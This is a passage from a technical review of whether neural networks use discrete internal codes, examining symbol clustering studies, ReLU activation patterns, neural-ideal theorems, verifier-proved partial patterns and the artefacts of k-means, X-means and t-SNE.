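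Some individual symbols occurred with many classes, while others occurred with only one or a few. In all four networks, these class-specific symbols were rare in early layers and more common in late ones. This agrees with the first study's finding, made with a different code map, that inputs of the same class draw together with depth.

Lee and Vijayan then repeated the analysis with the networks' predictions in place of the labels. They counted how often each symbol occurred with each predicted class, and used these counts to predict the networks' answers on the test images. The symbols were predictive of these answers too, and Lee and Vijayan think this raises the possibility that "DNNs could utilize symbols to make decisions".

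The two studies agree, but the same two researchers conducted both, and other groups do not appear to have repeated either one. *Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025), a paper on using self-consistency to make predictions more robust, cites the work on symbols. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* uses the first study's tool to find where a layer represents a given concept, so it doesn't provide evidence on whether map units are associated with the network's answers.

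### Label or prediction?

When the network classifies a photograph correctly, its answer is the same as the label, so a symbol that goes with the label "tiger" can't be distinguished from one that goes with the answer "tiger". Suppose the network is right about 90% of the test regions, and a table used to predict labels from symbols is right about 80% of them. The table must then agree with the network's answer on between 70% and 90% of the regions, whatever the symbols correspond to. Predicting the network's answers from the symbols therefore adds little evidence beyond predicting the labels.

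The selection of images makes the two readings even harder to separate. The symbols and the label table came from training images that the network had classified correctly, so the label and the network's answer were identical for every entry in the table. Lee and Vijayan did include misclassified images in the test. But if the test regions went through the same search as the training regions, the segmentation model had to find the object that the network had named. The search might still return the animal when a network called a leopard a jaguar, but it might find nothing when the network called it a sofa, and the image would then be dropped. The search would therefore remove many of the images that could help separate the two readings.

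The second study contains three sets of images on which label and answer do diverge.

The first case is the networks' ordinary mistakes. Lee and Vijayan define an expected symbol score for a class as the average probability that a region's nine symbols give to that class. Because softmax pushes these probabilities close to 0 or 1, the score is roughly the share of the nine symbols that favour the class. They computed the score for the most probable class according to the last layer's table, and found that it was significantly higher when the network was right than when it was wrong. When the network was wrong, the nine symbols tended to favour different classes.

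That makes the score useful as a measure of confidence. Like the first study, though, it leaves open whether the network uses the symbols to make its predictions, because a confusing image could produce both mixed symbols and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

The second set consists of images from outside the network's classes. The researchers took 18 classes from NINCO, a collection whose makers checked that no picture shows an ImageNet class, so the network's answer is always wrong. The symbols in the first three layers fitted the class suggested by the last layer less well than they did on ordinary images, and the researchers could use the score to tell the two kinds of image apart.

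In a more revealing experiment, which they call temporary learning, they split the symbols from the NINCO images at random into two halves, built a new table from one half and used it to classify the other. The table was right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with under 6% for guessing among the 18 classes. The symbols therefore distinguish classes that the networks have no output for, so at least some of the information they carry seems to be about the picture and not the network's answer.

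This is not proof, because a network might regularly mistake one unfamiliar frog for a particular familiar one, and its wrong answers would then reveal the class themselves. One could check by testing whether the symbols still separate the classes among images that got the same wrong answer.

### Symbols that outlast the answer

The third set, adversarial images, gives the clearest result. Lee and Vijayan altered validation images with AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03. They used the labels of the unaltered images to locate the objects and read off the symbols as before.

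The attacks barely changed the symbols. The expected symbol scores of attacked and unaltered images were so similar that the AUROC was close to 0.5. (The AUROC is the chance that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other, so 0.5 means the score does not distinguish the groups.) In the last layer, the symbols of attacked images indicated the original class as accurately as those of unaltered images did. The researchers conclude that the symbols are "much more resilient than the models' final predictions".

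They think this could make networks more reliable. If the symbols still indicate a tiger when the network predicts "toaster", the mismatch is a warning. When they recomputed the expected symbol score for the class the network had chosen, it differed significantly between attacked and unaltered images in all four networks. In an appendix, they suggest that a second network could use the symbols to correct the first one's hidden activations, an idea they took from the brain's loops between the thalamus and the cortex.

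The same result is evidence against the symbols determining the prediction, though this is an inference from their data and not a conclusion they draw. If symbols that indicate a tiger can precede the answer "tiger" on one image and "toaster" on another, something other than the symbols must determine which answer the network gives. For example, if the attack changed every answer and the symbols still indicated the original class 80% of the time, a reading of the symbols could match the network's actual answer on at most 20% of the attacked images. This kind of warning system works only because the symbols can indicate a different class from the one the network predicts. If they determined the prediction, they would have changed along with it and given no warning.

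Two details complicate the inference. One is that the table has only 78 columns, while an attacked network may give any of 1,000 answers. To compute the second version of the score, Lee and Vijayan had to restrict themselves to images whose answer was among the 78, and they report how many regions remained:

| Network | Regions, unaltered images | Regions, attacked images | Attacked as a share of unaltered |
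|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4,002 | 1,161 | 29% |
| ResNet50 | 4,320 | 1,432 | 33% |
| VGG19 | 3,989 | 1,015 | 25% |
| DenseNet121 | 4,133 | 765 | 19% |

If both columns started from the same regions, the attack changed most answers to classes that were not in the table. The table could not have given those answers whatever the symbols were, so its failure to match them was partly guaranteed. But a table with 1,000 columns would probably not have done much better, because adding columns would not change the symbols. The symbols for an attacked image of a tiger still favoured "tiger" over 77 other classes as reliably as those for an unaltered image.

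Each region also has nine symbols, and an attack could replace some of them with others that favour "tiger" too. The two images would then have different combinations of nine, even though the table gives the same class for both, and the full combination might still determine the prediction. But with up to 1,000 possible symbols in each of nine places, most combinations will hardly ever occur twice. A code made of these combinations would determine the prediction only trivially, as any unique pattern does, and it would fail the recurrence test. The proposal is useful only if single symbols, or votes among them, indicate the prediction, and the attack undermines that claim.

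### Did the reduction throw the answer away?

A defender of functional codes could reasonably reply that the symbols may have missed the change because the analysis discarded the values that changed. ResNet18's output layer takes as input the mean of each of the 512 feature maps over the whole image. The symbols come only from the object's region, after pooling, the removal of weak vectors, and a UMAP reduction from 512 numbers to three. Each vector then gets the label of its nearest cluster centre. A change to the background, or a small change in a direction that UMAP ignores, would therefore affect the output layer without changing the symbols.

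Small changes of this sort can be enough to change a prediction. In an invented example with 512 units, the weights that favour "toaster" over "tiger" are 0.05 for half the units and −0.05 for the rest. If an attack shifts every unit by 0.1 in the direction that helps "toaster", the difference between the two scores changes by 512 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.56, which can easily reverse a decision. The activation vector moves a distance of only 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3, whereas two vectors that differ by 1 in every unit are about 23 apart. A clustering method based on distance would therefore probably leave the attacked vector in its old cluster. In general, many small shifts that push a score in the same direction add up much faster in the score than in the distance.

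There is some evidence that this happens. According to Lee and Vijayan, an earlier study by Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich found that adversarial attacks did not noticeably change the representations in early layers but greatly changed those in late layers. If late activations do change this much under attack while the symbols stay the same, reducing the activations to symbols must filter out the change.

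So the reply is probably right, and the adversarial result doesn't rule out the general idea, since a different code map on the same layer might change whenever the answer does. But the reply also implies that the symbols the study found can miss changes that affect the answer. In terms of H = S + ε, the attack works through the residual ε. The output layer multiplies the whole vector by its weights, including the residual, and on attacked images the residual can outweigh the symbol. When that happens, the residual changes the answer, so the hidden response can't be treated as a symbol plus something negligible.

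A defender of functional codes could also reasonably limit the claim to ordinary images, since an attack drives the network into states it would never otherwise reach. On ordinary images, the symbol and the residual will usually favour the same class, and the symbol may well contribute to the prediction. But the evidence for this narrower claim must also come from ordinary images, where the label and the network's answer coincide too often to show which of the two the symbols track.

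The evidence that the symbols are resilient is also limited. AutoAttack searches for a change that alters the network's answer, without trying to alter the symbols. An attacker who knew about the symbols could search for a change that alters both. A security system would need to withstand that kind of attack, which the experiment did not test.

Neither study changed a code inside a network and recomputed the output. The adversarial tests come closest, but they alter the pixels, which affects every layer and every unit, including those that the symbols leave out. A more direct experiment would take an attacked image of a tiger and replace its last-layer vectors with the averages for their symbols, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. If the answer went back to "tiger", this would show that the symbols can determine the output when nothing interferes with them. If it stayed at "toaster" or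 became something else, the class that the table assigns to those symbols would not be the class that the output layer computes from them.

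## How much of the prediction does an on/off pattern fix?

Lee and Vijayan derived their symbols through a long series of reductions, any of which could have discarded information the network's prediction depended on. An on/off pattern requires only one such step, thresholding, and in a ReLU network we can work out exactly what information it keeps.

### One pattern, one linear function

An active ReLU unit passes its total through unchanged, so once we know which units are on, every unit's output is either zero or a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Weighted sums of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums, so the whole network reduces to a single linear function of the input. The inputs that share an on/off pattern in every layer form a linear region. The toy network has three:

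| Pattern | Inputs | h1 | h2 | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | x ≤ 0 | 0 | 2 − x | x − 2 | B |
| 11 | 0 < x < 2 | x | 2 − x | 2x − 2 | B up to x = 1, then A |
| 10 | x ≥ 2 | x | 0 | x | A |

Pattern 11 selects the function 2x − 2, but its sign still depends on x. With K classes, a pattern selects K linear functions, one for each class's score, and up to K different classes can have the highest score in different parts of the region.

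In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) prove that every input X′ with the same full pattern as X gets the output W·X′ + b, with the same W and b. The shared pattern alone doesn't guarantee the same class, so they add a condition on W·X′ + b. In the toy network, pattern 11 guarantees class A only when combined with the condition 2x − 2 > 0. Both hold when x is between 1 and 2.

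Some patterns fix the predicted class without any extra condition. Suppose a two-class network's score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, with no constant. Off units contribute nothing and on units have positive outputs, so if all the on units have positive weights, the score is positive whatever the size of their outputs. With two units, the first weighted positively and the second negatively, pattern 10 always gives a positive score and 01 a negative one. Pattern 11 turns on both units, so the class depends on the size of their outputs. In a layer with hundreds of active units, nearly every pattern will include weights of both signs. Such a pattern fixes the class only if the outputs vary too little within its region to change the sign of the score.

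How much the pattern determines also depends on which layers it covers. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units. In the first layer, the inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) produce activations (1, 1) and (1, 7). Thresholding gives both inputs the same pattern, with both units on, but the network puts them in different classes. In the second layer, (1, 0) switches on only the first unit and (4, 3) only the second, and there the pattern does determine the class.

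### Almost one pattern per image

To measure how often full patterns recur, He and colleagues define a redundancy ratio. If n inputs produce m distinct patterns, the ratio is

R = (n − m) / n

R is 0 if each of the n inputs has its own pattern and (n − 1)/n if they all share one. The toy network's four inputs produce three patterns, so R = 1/4.

R was close to zero for almost all networks trained on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). The exceptions were very narrow networks. With a single hidden layer of three units, R on MNIST was nearly 1, but this was almost unavoidable because three units allow only eight patterns. A network needs at least 16 hidden units for 60,000 images to all have different patterns.

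Although the patterns were nearly unique, those of the same class lay close together. The natural distance between two on/off patterns is the number of units in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. He and colleagues ran k-means on the patterns, with one prototype per class, and gave each resulting cluster a label. They also tried a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the recorded patterns closest to a new one and takes the commonest label among them. For five convolutional networks on MNIST, the accuracies were:

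| Network | Nearest neighbours | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

The k-means accuracies may be too high. He et al. describe trying every label on every cluster and reporting the highest accuracy, which could mean the accuracy of the best single cluster rather than an average over all ten.

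DenseNet-28's patterns carry almost as much class information as the others', since the nearest neighbours of an image nearly always have the right label, but k-means fails to recover the classes. To see how this can happen, suppose sevens with a crossbar and sevens without one form two well-separated groups. With ten prototypes, k-means may place two among the sevens and only one among the fours and nines combined. Every nine then gets the label 4, even though its nearest neighbours are all nines. Three mergers of this kind among ten equally common digits would reduce accuracy to about 70%. A poor clustering result therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks class information.

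### Precision against recurrence

Full on/off patterns are nearly unique to each image. They fail the recurrence test because a new image will usually have a pattern that the network never produced in training.

This also makes high fidelity easy to misread. Suppose x ranges evenly from −10 to 10 and a network's units cut that range into 500 equal regions. A single boundary between A and B falls inside at most one region, and the best guess for that region is right at least half the time, so the pattern's fidelity is at least 99.9%. Fidelity would be that high regardless of where the cuts fell or what the units responded to. The effect is weaker in the space of possible images, where a boundary passes through many regions, but adding units still raises fidelity and lowers recurrence.

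Uniqueness doesn't depend on learning either. He and colleagues found that the redundancy ratio on MNIST was almost 0 even for an untrained network, whose patterns gave poor class accuracy. But training did seem to change where the regions are small. On images of random noise, a trained network's redundancy ratio was above 0.8. To explain this, He and colleagues drew random lines through the linear regions and measured the longest stretch of line inside each. Regions around real digits were shorter than regions around noise, which fits their hypothesis that training divides up the part of the input space that contains data and leaves the rest unchanged.

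A single late layer gives a coarser pattern, which is more likely to recur. In networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, trained on CIFAR-10, almost every image had its own pattern in the first layer, and class accuracy from that layer was relatively poor. With each later layer, more images shared a pattern and class accuracy rose. The last layer alone did about as well as all five together. He et al. suggest that this gradual concentration explains how networks can have near-unique patterns and still generalise.

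Craighero and colleagues also worked backwards from the last layer, first grouping MNIST images by their pattern there. Wherever a group contained more than one prediction, they split it by the pattern in the layer before, continuing towards the input as needed. Their three networks had five hidden layers of between 8 and 32 units. The largest groups contained up to 2,000 images, but the average was only three to five, and most misclassified images ended up in groups of their own. Images that a network classified correctly at some point in training but later got wrong were also concentrated in the small groups. Because the procedure splits groups by prediction, it is partly built in that each group ends up with a single prediction, so the group sizes are more informative. Some patterns recur on many easy digits, while the difficult digits, where the label and the prediction are most likely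 to differ, mostly have patterns that no other image shares.

### Reading the class without the magnitudes

To test how much of the prediction a pattern fixes, He and colleagues discarded the activations' magnitudes and trained a logistic regression classifier on the 0s and 1s. Logistic regression learns a weight for every unit and class, then adds up the weights of the units that are on. It is too simple to just memorise the patterns, so its accuracy on test images is meaningful. As they widened the networks, this accuracy rose above 90% on MNIST and to about 50% on CIFAR-10, where it was similar to the networks' own accuracy on the raw photographs.

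The on/off states alone therefore carry a good deal of class information. However, accuracy here is measured against the labels, not the network's predictions, and at 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 the reader and the network could be right about entirely different images.

A newly trained reader also differs from the network's own later layers, which were trained to work with magnitudes. Suppose we keep the toy network's gates and replace the output of each active unit with its average over the inputs where it is on. That average is 5/3 for both h1 and h2. The scores become −5/3 for pattern 01, 0 for pattern 11 and +5/3 for pattern 10. A score of 0 means B, so the prediction for x = 1.5 changes from A to B, and the other three predictions stay the same. Retraining the later layers on the gates could not recover more than three of the four predictions, because pattern 11 occurs once with A and once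 with B. A pattern's fidelity is the upper limit for anything that reads only the gates. Without their usual magnitudes, the network's own later layers may fall well short of that limit, even if a new reader reaches it.

### Codewords and polynomials

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, September 2026) claims a much tighter link between on/off patterns and classes, and borrows an algebraic tool from mathematical neuroscience. The paper calls each on/off pattern a codeword. The allowed code space of a class y is the set of codewords that inputs of that class produce, and every other string of 0s and 1s is forbidden for y.

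Let u_i be the state of unit i, either 0 or 1. Each forbidden codeword v has a polynomial that is a product of one factor per unit. The factor is u_i if v has a 1 in place i, and 1 − u_i if it has a 0, so v = 10 gives u1(1 − u2). The polynomial equals 1 at v and 0 at every other codeword, so a codeword is allowed exactly when all of these polynomials equal zero there. They generate the neural ideal of the class, which contains every polynomial that can be built by multiplying them by other polynomials and adding the results. The main theorem is that a network assigns an input to class y if and only if every generator of the ideal of y equals zero at the input's codeword.

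We can test this on the toy network. Class A has the allowed codewords 10 and 11, so 00 and 01 are forbidden. The polynomials for the forbidden codewords are (1 − u1)(1 − u2) and (1 − u1)u2, which add up to 1 − u1. The ideal of A therefore amounts to the single condition 1 − u1 = 0, meaning that unit 1 is on. By the same steps, the ideal of B amounts to the condition that unit 2 is on.

One direction of the theorem holds. Whenever the network predicts A, x is greater than 1 and unit 1 is on. The converse fails at x = 0.5, where both units are on. Both ideals vanish there, so by the theorem the input would belong to both A and B, but the network predicts B.

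The proof of the converse wrongly assumes that an input outside class y must have a codeword outside the allowed code space of y. That is true only if no two classes share a codeword, meaning the pattern already has perfect fidelity. The theorem restates that condition in algebraic form and can't be used to show that it holds.

Even where the condition holds, the polynomials need not describe how the network works. With the idle third unit added, A has the codewords 101 and 111, and B has 010 and 110. The classes no longer share a codeword, so the theorem holds. The ideal of A has the generators 1 − u1 and 1 − u3. The first also vanishes on 110, so only 1 − u3 separates A from B, and it depends only on the third unit, the one unit that doesn't affect the network's prediction.

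Yerrapati and colleagues work through a network for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It has two hidden units, which are simply active or inactive. The OR unit needs at least one active input and the AND unit needs both. The codeword lists the two inputs first and then the hidden units:

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Codeword | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
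| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1010 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0110 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 | 0 |

In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the ideal for class 1 has the generators 1 − u3 (OR must be on), u4 (AND must be off), and 1 − u1 − u2 and u1u2, which together require exactly one active input. But the codeword includes the input itself, so no two inputs can share a codeword. The condition on u1 and u2 is just the definition of XOR, so it would appear in the ideal of any network that computed XOR.

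The hidden units alone have the patterns 00, 10, 10 and 11. Both inputs of class 1 produce 10 and neither input of class 0 does, so this pattern recurs and still fixes the class. It can do so because the units are only on or off, which makes the pattern the entire hidden state. In a ReLU network, the pattern leaves out the magnitudes of the active units.

The paper's larger example is a ReLU network for MNIST with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Yerrapati and colleagues report that images of the same digit tend to have similar codewords, but they don't report checking whether different digits share any codewords. They also group codewords by each image's true label, so when the network misclassifies an image, that image's codeword is added to the allowed space of a class the network did not predict.

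With 80 hidden units there are about 10^24 possible codewords, of which the training set can contain at most 60,000. A new image of a three may easily have a codeword that no training image had, and the ideal built from the training set would then reject it. According to another theorem in the paper, the ideal stops changing once the sample contains at least some number N0 of inputs. But if every training image has its own codeword, leaving out any one image changes the ideal, so N0 is the size of the whole training set.

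### Partial patterns and what a verifier checks

One can also coarsen a pattern by ignoring some units. Gopinath and colleagues define a partial pattern, which requires certain units to be on and others off, and leaves the rest free. If a star marks a free unit, the partial pattern ∗0 in the toy network means that unit 2 is off. It holds whenever x is at least 2, and it guarantees A. The pattern 1∗ holds for every positive x, so it doesn't guarantee any prediction.

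For a partial pattern σ and a class c, the claim to prove is:

for every input x, if x satisfies σ, then the network predicts c

Testing samples can't prove this guarantee, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore use a verifier, a program that searches for an input meeting a list of constraints and can prove that none exists. For each rival class, the verifier looks for an input that satisfies σ and gives the rival at least as high a score as c. Any such input is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no such input exists for any rival, the guarantee holds. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

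Verification is difficult because each ReLU unit that the constraints leave undecided can be on or off, and each additional one can double the number of linear functions to examine. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. A partial pattern helps the verifier by fixing some units in advance.

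Gopinath and colleagues find candidate patterns in two ways. In the first, they begin with the full pattern of one input and free the units step by step, calling the verifier each time, until freeing anything more would break the guarantee. In the second, they record the on/off states of one layer for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the class from them. Each branching point in the tree tests whether one unit is on, so each path through the tree is a partial pattern. They keep the paths on which all the recorded inputs have the same prediction and submit them to the verifier. If it finds a counterexample, they also fix the units that have the same state for all the recorded inputs that match the pattern.

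One experiment used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" and "clear of conflict". In the fifth layer, one partial pattern for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, or 28%. A proof based on this pattern succeeded within five minutes, after two rounds of strengthening. Using the pattern to prove a safety property of the network required fixing 48 of the layer's 50 units.

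Patterns that also fix the units of all earlier layers were much narrower. Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 of them, which together covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 each. The proofs are valid, but each pattern again comes close to identifying a single input.

A guarantee that a pattern fixes the prediction applies whether or not the prediction is correct. On a small MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that the network had classified as a 2, extracted a pattern from it and used the pattern to generate more images that the network misclassified in the same way. For some other patterns, the verifier found counterexamples, which are images that share a pattern with ordinary digits but are classified differently.

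### How far the proofs reach

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposed using partial patterns to specify which inputs a network should assign to a given class. The usual specification is a small neighbourhood around one image, which is too small to include any other real image. The partial pattern is instead built from the inputs of a class. It requires a unit to be on if at least a share δ of those inputs switch it on, and off if at least δ leave it off. Otherwise, the unit is free.

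Voting fixes far more units than are needed for a proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues start from the voted pattern, remove the constraint on one unit at a time, and leave it off if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. They applied this to a breast-tumour classifier with four layers of 32 units and an MNIST classifier with four layers of 256. Coverage is the share of a class's test inputs that satisfy the pattern.

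| Data and class | Units | Fixed by voting | Fixed at the end | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, class 0 | 128 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.3% |
| Tumours, class 1 | 128 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 1,024 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 1,024 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 1,024 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

These patterns are the best candidates so far for an on/off code that both recurs and fixes the prediction. The final pattern for the digit 0 lets 544 units be either on or off, so it covers a vast number of full patterns, and nearly all unseen zeros match it.

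Geng and colleagues count a pattern as a specification if it passes either of two tests. The stronger test requires every input that satisfies the pattern to get the right class, while the weaker one requires this only of inputs that also lie within a small distance of a reference image. The 98.8% of zeros covered may therefore include some with only the weaker guarantee. The patterns also may not be minimal, because a unit stays fixed whenever the verifier fails to answer within five minutes.

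Size remains the main obstacle. Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns for VGG-19, a photograph classifier with 8,192 units in the layers they examined, because no verifier can handle a network that large. They then took images that satisfied the pattern of their class and made 100 altered versions of each that the network misclassified. Every altered image violated the pattern. Lee and Vijayan's symbols had hardly changed under attack, so on/off states in late layers seem to reflect something that those symbols did not. However, a single deviating unit is enough to violate a VGG-19 pattern, and on average the patterns also exclude about 60% of the ordinary training images of their own class.

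The newest tool in this line of work is *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which automates the 2019 method and extends it to numerical thresholds, such as "unit 5 is above 2,203". Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman demonstrate it on a small MNIST network, where they tested an on/off pattern for the digit 2 in a hidden layer of 32 units. The pattern covered 18% of the twos in the test set. The verifier ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

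A threshold rule for the digit 5 did better. It covered 78% of the fives, and the verifier proved in 15 seconds that no input satisfying the rule is classified as any of the other nine digits, provided inputs and activations stay within the ranges seen in training. But the rule applies to a layer of ten units, apparently the output layer with one score per digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be below 1,779. Only the score for 9 can also exceed 2,202.6, so the rule itself excludes the other eight digits and leaves only 9 for the verifier to rule out. The guarantee is sound but provides almost no evidence about hidden codes.

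The tool also produces rules for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but the evidence for these rules is only empirical. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that separate CLIP's correct classifications of cars and trucks from its errors, using 263,168 activations per image and fewer than 500 images. Both rules they show were perfect on the training images. On the test images, the rule for correct classifications was right 67.0% of the time. The reported figures imply that the test set contained 100 correct classifications and 49 errors, so predicting that every classification was correct would have been right 67.1% of the time. With so many activations to choose from, a search can find a rule that fits a few hundred images perfectly but carries no information about others.

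### Guarantees that rest on an idle unit

A proof is stronger evidence than fidelity measured on a sample because it covers every input in the set it describes, including inputs that nobody has recorded. It establishes that, within that set, the pattern is sufficient to fix the prediction. It doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, as the toy network with the idle third unit illustrates.

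In this example, the two class A inputs have the patterns 111 and 101, which differ only in the second unit, so voting in the 2024 method gives 1∗1. Freeing the first unit leaves ∗∗1, and the guarantee still holds because the third unit is on only when x is greater than 1. Freeing the third unit instead leaves 1∗∗, and the guarantee fails for x between 0 and 1. The method therefore ends with ∗∗1, whatever order it tries the units in. For class B, it ends with ∗∗0.

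These specifications each fix a single unit, never overlap, and together cover every input. But the unit they fix, the third, has a weight of zero in the score. Without it, the voted pattern for A would be 1∗, the guarantee would fail, and the method would find no specification. A search for short patterns with wide coverage can therefore select a unit that has no effect on the prediction, if its state happens to follow the class more closely than that of any unit that does affect it.

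Geng and colleagues hope that minimal patterns will reveal "potential causal links" between units and a network's robustness. Few weights in a large trained network are exactly zero, so many of the units in a minimal pattern may well contribute to the answer, but the proof can't show which ones do. The verifier checks only combinations of states that some input produces, and in those combinations the third unit is on only when h1 and h2 have values that make the network predict A. The same limit applies to proofs that use a layer's pattern as an intermediate step. Gopinath and colleagues proved one ACAS Xu property in 7 minutes instead of 31 by showing first that the relevant inputs lead to a certain pattern in layer five, and then that this pattern leads to the right advice. A unit can be part of such a pattern without passing anything on to the next layer.

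## Are the clusters in the activations or in the method?

The network determines the boundaries between on/off patterns, which lie where its units switch on, but an algorithm determines the boundaries between k-means clusters or map units. The algorithm returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even when the vectors have no groups, so getting a partition is not evidence that the activations fall into discrete patterns.

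### Dividing nine evenly spaced points

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 for nine inputs. Every gap is the same size, so there are no groups. With K = 2 and starting prototypes at 0 and 1, k-means runs as follows:

| Round | Prototypes | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0 and 4.5 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 and 5.5 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 8 |
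| 4 | 1.5 and 6 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 8 |

By the usual measures, this is a good clustering. The total squared distance is 60 with one prototype and 15 with two, a reduction of 75%. Another common measure is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It is close to 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart and close to 0 for clusters that are barely separated. The nine points average 0.54, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 is reasonable structure.

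As in the toy network, the result depends on the starting prototypes. Placing them at 7 and 8 gives the mirror image, with 0 to 4 in one cluster and 5 to 8 in the other.

### Many images, few map units

Lee and Vijayan (2022) tested whether a layer maps groups of inputs onto the same internal code. They reasoned that they could reject the idea if the hidden representations did not group together. They trained their main map, which had 20 by 20 units, on 50,000 images. Each of the 400 units is therefore the best match for 125 images on average, whatever the activations look like. The mapping had to be many-to-one, so this part of the test could not have failed.

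They also found that some units were the best match far more often than others. This would happen whether the activations formed separate groups or a single cloud that was denser in some places. Their third piece of evidence is that a few principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) account for much of the variation in shallow layers. That shows the activations have few dimensions, but not that they have few states, since even a one-dimensional line contains infinitely many points.

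Lee and Vijayan tried maps from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 units and noticed no significant dependence on size. The average number of images per unit must have ranged from 500 down to about 31. If a layer had 300 distinct codes, the smallest map would have had to merge many of them, and the largest would have had more units than codes. The results show no sign of a threshold where the map becomes large enough to separate the codes.

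### A count that hits its ceiling

In the 2024 study of symbols, X-means chose the number of clusters. It splits a cluster in two whenever the split improves the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Under the limit of 1,000 clusters per layer that Lee and Vijayan set, the counts were:

| Layer | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
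|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 967 | 837 | 895 |
| 2 | 940 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ten of the sixteen counts are exactly 1,000, almost certainly because X-means reached its limit in those layers. These counts are therefore only lower bounds on the number of clusters X-means would have returned without the limit. Lee and Vijayan take the rise from early to late layers as a sign that activation vectors become less alike with depth. That may be right, but we can't tell from the counts how much less alike they become, since every network had reached the limit by the third layer.

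Even a cluster count below the ceiling may not match the number of distinct groups in the activations. X-means models each cluster as a round cloud, so if the activations formed one long thread, X-means would tend to keep cutting it until the pieces were about as long as they were wide. The number of clusters would then depend on the thread's proportions.

Lee and Vijayan kept the limit because many of the symbols went with the same classes and looked redundant. They tested whether the number of clusters mattered by running ordinary k-means on ResNet18 with 500 to 2,500 clusters. In the last layer, the symbols predicted the label with an accuracy of 0.782 at 500 clusters, then 0.805, 0.812, 0.809 and 0.819 as the number rose to 2,500, a gain of less than four percentage points with five times as many symbols.

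They conclude that the symbols' predictive power doesn't depend much on exactly how many symbols there are. That helps anyone who wants to use the symbols as a tool, but it weakens the claim that the network has a particular set of codes, because no number in this range stands out as the right one.

The activations could still have a natural number of clusters below 500. Suppose the last layer had one compact group for each of the 78 classes. With 500 clusters, k-means would split each group into about six pieces that all correspond to the same class, so splitting them further would hardly change the accuracy. But accuracy would also be nearly flat if the activations formed a continuum with a separate stretch for each class, because finer pieces only help near the borders between classes. Results for 20, 50, 80 and 150 clusters would be more informative. With 78 compact groups, accuracy should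 climb steeply and level off soon after 78 clusters, while on a continuum it would probably rise more gradually.

### Maps that exaggerate the gaps

Another problem with the symbols is that X-means clustered the output of UMAP, not the activation vectors themselves. Researchers often look for clusters in plots made with UMAP and t-SNE, a closely related method.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

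The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. It turns the distances d from point i to the other points into probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The sum runs over all the other points k, and σ_i sets how far point i's neighbourhood extends. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does everything t-SNE computes from them, including the picture.

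For example, suppose points fall into two groups, with a distance of 1 between points in the same group and 3 between points in different groups. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. All the points are now nearly equidistant, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

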